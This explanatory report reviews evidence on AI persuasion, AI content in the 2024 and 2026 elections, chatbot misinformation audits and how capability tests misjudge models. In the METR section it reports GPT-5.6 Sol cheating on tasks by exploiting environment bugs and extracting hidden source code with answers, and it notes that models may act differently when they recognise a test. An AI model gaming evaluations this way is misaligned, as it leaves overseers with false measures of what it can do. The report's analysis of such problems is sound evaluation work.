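All of these experiments recruited people who had agreed to take part, and most paid them for their attention. Participants may report a change of mind to please the researchers. This probably has little effect on the comparison between AI and human persuaders, because people did not know which they were talking to and would have had the same reason to please either. It is more likely to distort the measured total effect of a conversation.

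Following up with participants provides a partial check. One month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people who had talked to AI or human persuaders five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the issues again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

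If opinions kept losing 60% of the shift every month, only about 1% of it would remain after five months. The best estimate for AI is that 14% remains, so most of the effect seems to fade quickly and a small part seems to last. The part that lasts is hard to explain as politeness, but the other 86% could have been either a real change that wore off or no change at all.

Shorter studies found similar results. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think were still slightly warmer towards Republicans a week later, by about 0.15 standard deviations. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports no lasting change in its main outcomes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is an exception. It found an effect on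 moral judgments that was at least as large after two weeks as on the day, but it had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely significant.

Outside a study, people also have to be willing to talk to the chatbot. The conversations with the strongest effects lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which is some sign that people don't mind. But they had signed up for a study, and committed partisans may be the least likely to seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them.

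Willingness matters because the effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people reached, *r*, multiplied by the average effect on each, *e*:

average shift = *r* × *e*

If 2% of a country had a conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, the national average would move by about a quarter of a point. A message that moved people by only one point but reached half the country would move the average about twice as much. For mass persuasion, reaching a large audience may therefore be harder than having the most persuasive model, and may matter more. A small shift could decide a close election if it lasted until polling day, but none of these experiments measured votes.

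Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. Someone who controlled a popular assistant could influence users in conversations they had started for other reasons. Warnings may not help much. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially reduce its effect.

The experiments also gave each participant only one side of the argument. In real disputes, people hear from opponents, friends and the news, and some of the effect may disappear when someone argues the other side. Assuming that opposing effects add up, two campaigns using equally persuasive models on the same voters would cancel each other out. If one campaign used AI and the other used people as good as the elite debaters, the campaign with AI would have an advantage of 4 to 5 points immediately after the conversations.

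None of these studies tested whether effects add up in this way, or whether repeated conversations make them last. Even with equal access, the companies that supply the models would keep a good deal of power. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a supplier could favor one of two competing customers by deciding which positions its model will argue for.

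## Whether persuasive and fabricated content changes what the public believes

In experiments, a conversation with a chatbot can move opinions by 10 points or more on a 100-point scale. Campaigns and foreign governments used AI in the elections of 2024 and 2026, yet its effect on the results was hard to see. These can both be true because a message has to get through four stages to affect an election. Someone has to make it (production), people have to see it (reach), it has to change what they think (belief), and that change has to alter what they do (behaviour). Persuasion experiments skip the reach stage by paying people to take part. Election results reflect only the behaviour stage, where AI content is one of many influences on voters.

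AI makes persuasive content cheaper to produce. Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, says in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) that a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. The savings at the other stages are smaller or less certain. AI does not lower the price of television time or give an unknown account followers, although it can help the account get its posts past moderators. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer, says in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) that propagandists can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get through.

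### Reach as the bottleneck

Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, argue that people's limited time and attention are the main obstacle to AI misinformation. During a campaign, people already receive more messages than they can take in. The internet was full of false stories before AI, and most went unnoticed. More supply would matter only if people wanted more misinformation than they could find, and Simon and Altay see no sign of that. The heaviest consumers of misinformation are a small group who seek it out.

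They also argue that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more effect than a flawless one shared by an average user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. Using AI to improve a video's quality does little to make its source more trustworthy.

The argument is incomplete because campaigns can use the money they save on production to reach more people. A campaign with $3 million that spends $2 million on filming a scene has $1 million left for airtime. If it can generate the same scene for $200,000, it has $2.8 million left and can reach nearly three times as many people. Few campaigns film anything so expensive, so the gain is usually much smaller.

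### The deepfakes of 2024

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections around the world, compiled by WIRED, to test fears about AI misinformation. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report finding no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. For example, one candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to read out messages he had typed. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government.

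Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each of the 39 deceptive cases, hiring a video editor, a voice actor or a Photoshop expert to produce something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A robocall that imitated Joe Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary was a fixed recording that an impersonator could have made. "Cheap fakes", which use older methods such as slowing video or cutting it misleadingly, were also more common. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found seven times as many of them as AI fakes about the US election.

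This is good evidence that AI was not essential to the deceptions people caught in 2024, but weaker evidence about the ones they missed, since a successful fake may never get onto a list. The cost comparison also applies only to single items, such as a false video that someone can be hired to make cheaply. Hiring people to hold a million private conversations would be expensive, and none of the 78 cases tests what AI adds to conversations on that scale.

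Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it. That limits how many votes it can change, but a campaign also needs its supporters to donate and turn out. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A New York University centre suggested that AI-made advertisements probably do more to mobilise voters and raise money than to change how anyone votes, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026).

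### The midterms of November 2026

The 2026 US midterms were a much larger test. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the whole 2024 campaign. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that by the last weekend before the vote on 3 November, the project had identified close to 300 such advertisements, with more than $187 million spent on them. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

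The $187 million total is uncertain in both directions. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers looked for news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so they must have missed some advertisements. But the count also includes advertisements in which AI only touched up a picture or filled in a crowd, as the researchers explain in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), so the total doesn't measure spending on deception.

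*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NHPR, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the money behind such ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought many of the ads were too absurd to work. A voter in Dallas remembered thinking that one was "so clearly fake" but could not recall anything else about it.

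Sponsors spent an average of roughly $600,000 per advertisement to put the advertisements in front of people, so lack of reach does not explain this outcome. If the advertisements failed, they failed to change what people believed or did.

Foreign operations fit the reach argument better. CNA, citing the network analysis firm Graphika, reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation known as Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts and more than 1,000 bots, but aimed them at Israeli and French elections as well as the American one. X suspended over 13,000 accounts that it linked to China, Russia and Iran, but gave no detailed evidence, according to Yang's *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts Linked To China, Russia And Iran*. These counts measure how much the operations produced, which is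 weak evidence of how many voters read any of it.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories, which it placed in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The stories were good enough for real editors to publish, so the operation reached those outlets' readers and gained some of their credibility. In this case, better production increased reach and also made the source look trustworthy, which Simon and Altay had thought AI could hardly achieve. How many people read the stories is unknown, and most were about relations between the United States and Iran rather than the midterms.

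Assessments that look only at votes may also miss other effects of influence operations. Darren Linvill, who studies these operations at Clemson University, told AP (2026) that the Chinese network Spamouflage had "no chance" of tipping the balance in a real political conversation. He thought it had been more effective at suppressing information, because it harasses members of the Chinese diaspora whose views Beijing dislikes.

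### Why the result cannot measure the effect

The midterm results cannot establish that AI advertising did not work, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it. Suppose the advertisements moved one voter in 100 from the Democrat to the Republican in a race that the Republican would otherwise have lost by six points. The Republican would still have lost by four, and the advertisements would look useless even though the same shift could have decided a closer race.

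Other influences were much larger. Voters were worried about the cost of living and the president's approval was low, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). Spending on all political advertisements had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, so AI-made ones made up about 6% of that incomplete total. Campaigns may also spend more when they are behind, which would make an effective advertisement seem to cause defeat.

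Many polls predicted the Democratic victory, but that doesn't help much in judging whether AI-made advertisements changed opinions. The people polled had already been seeing the advertisements for months, so the polls would have included any change in opinion by then and still matched the result.

The Texas Senate race shows why election results are weak evidence of whether AI-made advertisements work. One such advertisement supporting Ken Paxton showed his Republican rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won the primary. His campaign then used AI-made attacks on the Democrat, James Talarico, and Paxton lost the general election. The two results would support opposite conclusions about whether the advertisements worked.

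Without AI, the sponsors would probably have spent most of the $187 million on ordinary advertisements, so even if the advertisements persuaded people, AI may have added almost nothing to their effect.

To measure how advertisements affect voting, researchers need to know who saw which ones. No study published by late November 2026 appears to link that exposure to individual votes.

### Chatbots already have an audience

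People who worry about AI persuasion respond to the argument about reach by noting that a chatbot does not need followers or airtime, because users come to it with questions. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone who can influence the answers can therefore reach people without social media.

For elections, this audience is still fairly small. In October, 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Even if all of them had moved 13 points in the same direction, the national average would have shifted by only about one point. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that users of two chatbots asked factual political questions much more often than they asked whom to vote for (reported in Bode and Groome,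 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*).

More people come across AI answers than seek them out. The Standard reports that in a survey by a political consultants' foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, while two in five had already received election details through an AI summary in a search engine. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw such a summary were less likely to open another website, so fewer of them would come across a correction.

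Princeton researchers came close to observing what chatbots tell real voters. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races before the election, and 167 about a week after it. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated how far each answer favoured either party.

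With memory on, answers leaned slightly towards the user's own side, by 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it, though the second figure could be due to chance. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) also reports a change in voting advice. Before the vote, when asked which candidate suited a voter with a given priority, ChatGPT named one in only 2 of 576 answers. After the vote, when asked whom the user *should have* voted for, it named one in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those candidates were Democrats.

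The researchers cannot tell whether ChatGPT's answers changed because the election was over or because the question was in the past tense. Either way, a company's rules can determine whether millions of people receive a recommendation, and outsiders may notice only if they are testing at the time. The audit measured answers to questions researchers had written. It did not record what users would have asked or whether an answer changed anyone's vote.

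### Seeding what chatbots read

Outsiders can also try to influence chatbots by flooding the web with material meant for language models to learn from or find in a search, which researchers call "LLM grooming". Lawfare describes how NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in 2025 on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites backed by the Kremlin. Such sites need hardly any human readers of their own, because their claims can reach people through chatbots that repeat them.

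American campaigns have an interest in this too. A left-wing group has launched CampSight, a platform that tracks what models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it, and a conservative centre studies which sources models cite most. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," the centre's director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic. Publishing accurate information where a model will find it is ordinary campaigning, but the same technique works for false information.

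LLM grooming probably works best in a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a test in which researchers in Manchester and Bern gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to UTS (2025). Pulse Z adds that most of those references were made to debunk the claims, and that they were concentrated on questions mainstream outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that missing information explained the references better than deliberate grooming did.

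The two explanations overlap, because an operation can look for a void and fill it. The study also tested few questions and is now dated. The newest chatbot versions that Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) compared in an appendix were GPT-4o and Grok-3.

### How audits choose their questions

NewsGuard's own audits are much more worrying. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers about topics in the news, up from 18% in August 2024. The rate was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

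The near doubling is partly a result of chatbots answering more often. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that they declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose by about a third, from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%. The share of all questions that received an answer without the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether users are better off depends on how the harm from the additional false answers compares with the value of the additional useful ones.

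According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard starts from claims it already knows to be false and words each question in three ways: one is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to get round the chatbot's safeguards. Critics say that high failure rates depend on obscure topics and very specific wording that few users would choose. NewsGuard could reply that it is testing how chatbots withstand propaganda, so hard questions are appropriate.

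In another audit, Forum AI asked four chatbots about the news, including elections, and graded the answers for errors, bias and choice of sources (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Bode and Groome describe an audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton asked when, where and how to vote and who was eligible.

| Audit | What it asked about | Answers with a false claim or error |
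|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Known false claims in the news | 35% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Kremlin-linked narratives | 5% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | Nearly 36% |
| Greene, 2026 | Voting logistics | About 5 to 8% |

A simple formula shows how audits of the same chatbot can differ so much. If a share *s* of the questions fall in data voids, where the chatbot repeats falsehoods at a rate *f*₁, and it does so at a rate *f*₂ elsewhere, the overall rate is

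*F* = *s* × *f*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *f*₂

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot is wrong 40% of the time in data voids and 2% of the time elsewhere. An audit that draws 85% of its questions from voids would report an error rate of 34%. Users who draw only one question in 50 from voids would get false answers less than 3% of the time. Riddle, a publication about Russia, likewise considers the two camps' findings compatible. Estimating public exposure from an audit score requires *s*, the share of users' questions that fall in voids, but the audits do not estimate it for ordinary users. That share may also rise suddenly when news breaks and reliable reports have yet to appear.

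Later tests are somewhat more reassuring. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots handled them well, but some AI summaries in search engines did less well. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, found that chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories.

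Companies can also fill information gaps themselves. Before the midterms, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles official voting information. ChatGPT cited Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to questions about voting advice. In the Princeton audit a week after the vote, ChatGPT cited it in none of its answers to these questions.

### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

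Fakes can do damage even if nobody believes them. Once people know that AI can fabricate a convincing recording, a politician caught on a real one can claim it is fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical about AI misinformation, list it among the real dangers of synthetic media.

Suppose that 10 genuine recordings of politicians misbehaving circulate alongside one fake, and that viewers cannot tell them apart. A viewer who sees one of them should be 91% confident that it is genuine. If 10 fakes circulate instead of one, the viewer should be only 50% confident. The additional fakes make the genuine recordings weaker evidence, which helps anyone with something to hide, even though no viewer has made a mistake or come to believe a falsehood.

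Asking a chatbot whether content is AI-generated may not help. The Brennan Center found that most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material.

Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who has studied deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that the larger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot capture. This is his expert judgement, and surveys from the midterms don't test it directly. About 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, NHPR reports. In another survey, 95% of respondents considered it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. These figures measure worry and disapproval, not whether people have stopped believing genuine recordings or trust elections less because of AI.

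The second claim would be particularly hard to establish, because other things also reduce trust. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center says that the president and his administration repeat many falsehoods about American elections. Simon and Altay suggest that a flood of AI content may also affect trust in a useful way, by making people value authentic sources more.

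Researchers can test the liar's dividend more directly by showing people a genuine recording of a politician, telling a randomly chosen half that the politician calls it fake, and comparing how many in each half believe the recording is real. Repeating the experiment every year with the same kinds of recording would show whether the excuse is becoming more effective. Researchers could also track how often politicians use this excuse and whether they escape consequences, to learn how much it matters outside the experiment.

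### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Laboratory evidence that AI can persuade people conflicts with elections that show little visible AI influence only if the participants resemble voters and enough voters have had similar conversations. To test this, field studies would have to measure exposure, belief and behaviour in the same people.

A campaign or streaming service could randomly assign households to see an AI-made advertisement, an ordinary one with the same message, or neither. Researchers could use advertisements the campaign already planned to run, so they would not have to deceive anyone themselves. They would survey people soon after the advertisements ran and again after the vote. Public records show who voted but not for whom, so researchers would have to ask people which candidate they chose.

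For chatbots, researchers could invite a random half of a large group to use one to research an election, and ask everyone's permission to see their conversations. Suppose the invitation raised the share of people who consulted a chatbot by 20 percentage points, and 5% of those additional users switched to one candidate as a result. Support for that candidate would then differ by one percentage point between the two groups. Detecting that difference with the customary 80% chance would take about 39,000 people in each group, which is more than most academic studies can recruit but few for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

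Companies also hold records that outsiders lack. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that chatbots' answers vary between users, change often and disappear, so researchers usually can't reconstruct what people saw. Chara Podimata of MIT, who helped run a large study of chatbots' answers during the 2024 campaign, told Fortune (2025) that such monitoring should become "a staple of every election". The monitoring would have to begin before the campaign and include consenting users' real conversations as well as test questions.

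Different findings would support different explanations of the quiet elections.

| Possible explanation | What a field study would find |
|---|---|
| AI reached too few people | Lasting changes among the people it reached, but few of them |
| The effects faded | Changes soon after exposure that had mostly gone by polling day |
| Paid participants are unusually easy to persuade | Little change in ordinary users, even on the same day |
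| Opposing messages cancelled out | Changes in both directions, with little overall shift |

The first would be the least reassuring for future elections, because more people are using chatbots. If ordinary users barely changed their minds even on the day of a conversation, that growth would matter much less.

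## How tests come to understate or overstate current capabilities

If paid participants are easier to persuade than ordinary voters, persuasion experiments overstate how well chatbots persuade voters. Tests in biology and hacking have similar problems and can overstate or understate capabilities. Whether a result is too low or too high also depends on the threat model. A trial in which beginners use a chatbot clumsily may accurately measure what such beginners can do with it, but greatly understate what people with a year's practice can do.

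### Why results can be too low

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and practice needed to get a model's best performance. When it is weak, a test measures the user's limits as well as the model's. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; distinct from the older LAB-Bench) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents what the scientists should do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they did have the relevant knowledge.

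The scores are probably too low for experts, who might supply such a hint without thinking about it. They may be about right for beginners, who would not know which sentence to add. The test is small, though, and each agent tried each task only once.

Some trial participants hardly use the model they are given. Hong and colleagues report that in Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial, AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. More than two-thirds of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test include an image, so these participants never used an ability that had helped make the models look dangerous.

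If a share *u* of a group uses a model in a way that raises their chance of success by *e*, the group's average chance of success rises by *u* × *e*. For example, if sending photographs added 10 percentage points for the 60% of participants who did so, the trial would show a gain of 6 points, but an attacker who knew to send them would gain the full 10.

It is unclear whether uploading images helped people grow cells. The number of images they uploaded did not predict their success, but the estimate was imprecise, and some people may have sent photographs because their cells were dying. In his essay for METR, Righetti says researchers need more data to know whether images help.

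Refusals also lower scores. When Zhang and colleagues ran models alone on their long virology problem, they scored each refusal as zero. If a model refuses 20% of questions and gets 60% of the others right, its score is 48%. That score describes the model with its safeguards, and someone who got around them would get a score closer to 60%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

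Test results also depend on the time and tools available. Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study between sessions. Righetti adds that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a test at release can miss help that the same model will give later.

Models can also become outdated during a trial. GPT-5 became available to Active Site's participants on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available with five sessions left. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' study, and only 11% of participants used it. The models in both studies were several months old by the time the studies were published.

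Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a low score weaker evidence that they lack an ability.

### Why results can be too high

Experts write most biology benchmarks in technical language. Someone who can describe a failed experiment in the right terms has already done part of the diagnosis. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A benchmark score may therefore be a fair guide to how much a model helps a trained biologist but overstate how much it helps a beginner.

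Another cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

If a model would get 40% of unfamiliar questions right but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, it scores 46%. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online, where developers might also have collected them as training data. In an uplift trial, answers posted online can instead make the AI look less useful, because people in the comparison group can find them without its help.

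Test material is often tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) warns that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Active Site's trial used real experiments but tested each task separately, so a small mistake in one was less likely to ruin the next.

Participants may also want the AI to do well. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 research papers, with or without an AI agent. The agent helped them finish faster and recover when they got stuck. However, all five participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they had the agent. They published their session logs so that others could check for bias.

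Weak incentives can have a similar effect. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. They had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a search engine, and when the comparison group makes less effort, AI looks more helpful than it is. In cyber tests, success rates may be too high because nobody is defending the simulated network.

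### What a null result excludes

Even a well-designed trial may be too small to detect an effect. Its power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if there is a real difference of a given size. Let *p*₀ be the success rate without AI, *p*₁ the rate with it and *n* the number of people in each group. By the normal approximation, a one-sided 5% test has 80% power when

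*p*₁ − *p*₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √{[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / *n*}

The number 1.645 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. In Active Site's trial, each group had about 76 people, and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. To give the trial a good chance of detecting the effect, AI would have had to triple the success rate, to a *p*₁ of about 20%.

| True success rate with AI, if the rate without it is 6.6% | Chance of a significant result |
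|---|---|
| 6.6% (no effect) | 5% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 13.2% (double) | 39% |
| 20% (triple) | 80% |
| 27% | 97% |

Hong and colleagues' own calculation gives similar figures, with statistical power of 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them.

Pilot tests and expert advice had led the team to expect the work to be easier for novices than it was, so they had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Those rates would have given the trial 90% power. The same proportional gain from a baseline of 6.6% would reach only 14.2%, and the trial had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting that.

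With five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed 13 for a statistically significant difference. If 12 people with AI had succeeded, more than twice as many as without it, the result would still have been "no significant difference".

The trial's null result limits how many novices like its participants could succeed with mid-2025 models better than it limits the ratio between the two groups' success rates. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which makes a true success rate above about 13% unlikely. But the five successes among 76 people in the internet group are compatible with a true rate of only 3%, so AI could still have doubled the rate from 3% to 6%. Neither limit applies to newer models, trained users or people with more time.

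The test was also one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit. If bad advice had made the AI group much worse at cloning, the harm could not have counted as statistically significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show, and a one-sided test rests on a similar assumption.

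Researchers whose study has low statistical power can recruit more people, or they can aim to describe the results instead of testing for significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* takes the second approach, on the grounds that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But an official deciding whether a gain is large enough to justify new safeguards still needs an estimate of its size.

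### How scoring rules move a result

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon for a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

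| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same model's performance therefore produced estimates that differ more than 20-fold. The rule for handling cheating runs matters so much partly because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

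Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success makes the estimate too high for ordinary work, which usually has no hidden answer to find. For cyber risk, though, accessing files that someone has tried to hide is close to the skill being assessed. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

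METR's suite is also close to saturation, meaning models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them or rule anything out. If a model solved all five of the longest tasks at the first attempt, its true success rate on such tasks could be as low as 55% or nearly 100%, and the suite has too few harder tasks to show the difference.

Ordinary marking rules can also have a large effect on how much AI seems to improve performance. Several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, used all-or-nothing marking. Suppose each question has six statements to judge, and AI raises the chance of judging each one correctly from 80% to 90%. If the judgements are independent and all six must be correct, the share of questions answered correctly rises from 26% (0.8⁶) to 53% (0.9⁶). AI would seem to double performance under this rule, but to improve it by only an eighth if each statement earned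 a mark.

After their trial, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original threshold, because participants had received too little DNA to work with. They did this before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group. The lower threshold still affects the published success rates, which don't measure how many novices could meet the original standard.

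### What forecasters expected

While Active Site's trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | With AI |
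|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the success rates the most, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But their two medians imply the smallest proportional gain from AI, about 1.3 times, which is close to what Hong and colleagues later estimated by combining data from all the tasks. There were only 17 virologists, so the match may be luck.

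In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 research projects and found that, on average, forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found. Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate, and those who were more confident tended to be less accurate. The average forecast was still quite a good predictor of a project's result.

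Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster in the near term than most forecasters expected. Extrapolating from past progress has also given estimates that were too low. For example, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of the UK AI Security Institute's trends for cyber tasks.

People have therefore underestimated how quickly scores would rise and overestimated how much high-scoring models would help a beginner in the laboratory. Both errors can affect forecasts based on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, experts predicted that the risk of a large human-caused epidemic would rise substantially if models passed certain performance tests. Models may pass such tests sooner than expected, but this may also add less risk than expected. The two errors partly offset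 each other, though they may not be the same size.

Parry and colleagues told 65 of the forecasters the trial's results and surveyed them again. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since they had just seen a single imprecise result and one another's forecasts.

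### Checks on the direction of error

Testing models alone on tasks that people attempt with AI can show whether people are getting the most from the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. This suggests that novices could have scored up to 18 points higher by using the same models better. Part of the gap is due to hindsight, however, because participants could not know in advance which model would do best. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI and the average model both scored about 41%, so there was less sign that novices were underusing the models. If people with AI outscore every model alone, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam, testing a model alone understates what its users can do.

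This check is less useful for physical work, which a language model cannot do by itself. Researchers can instead test newer models on the points where participants received bad advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. They got better answers, which suggests that the 2025 trial's result is too low for current models. This kind of re-test needs no new participants and could take days instead of months. But it shows only that the advice has improved. A participant who received better advice would have asked different questions next, and might still have failed at the physical work.

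Registering predictions before a trial makes it harder for people to dismiss a result they dislike as a quirk of the trial. Researchers can ask forecasters what they expect and how each possible result would change their view of the risk. Parry and colleagues' respondents said that if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Researchers can also register how they will count refusals, cheating and partial successes, so that nobody can choose the counting rules after seeing how they affect the result.

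## What each kind of error does to preparedness

An error in a test matters most when somebody acts on the result. The large AI companies have policies that tie test results to precautions in advance, so a score that is too low can delay a needed safeguard, and one that is too high can lead to an unnecessary one.

### How a result triggers a safeguard

Anthropic describes the principle behind its original 2023 policy as "if-then". If a model exceeded a set level of ability, then the company should add stricter safeguards, for example against misuse or against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It makes sense to choose these safeguards in advance, because once a finished model is waiting for release, the people judging it have an incentive to treat ambiguous results as reassuring.

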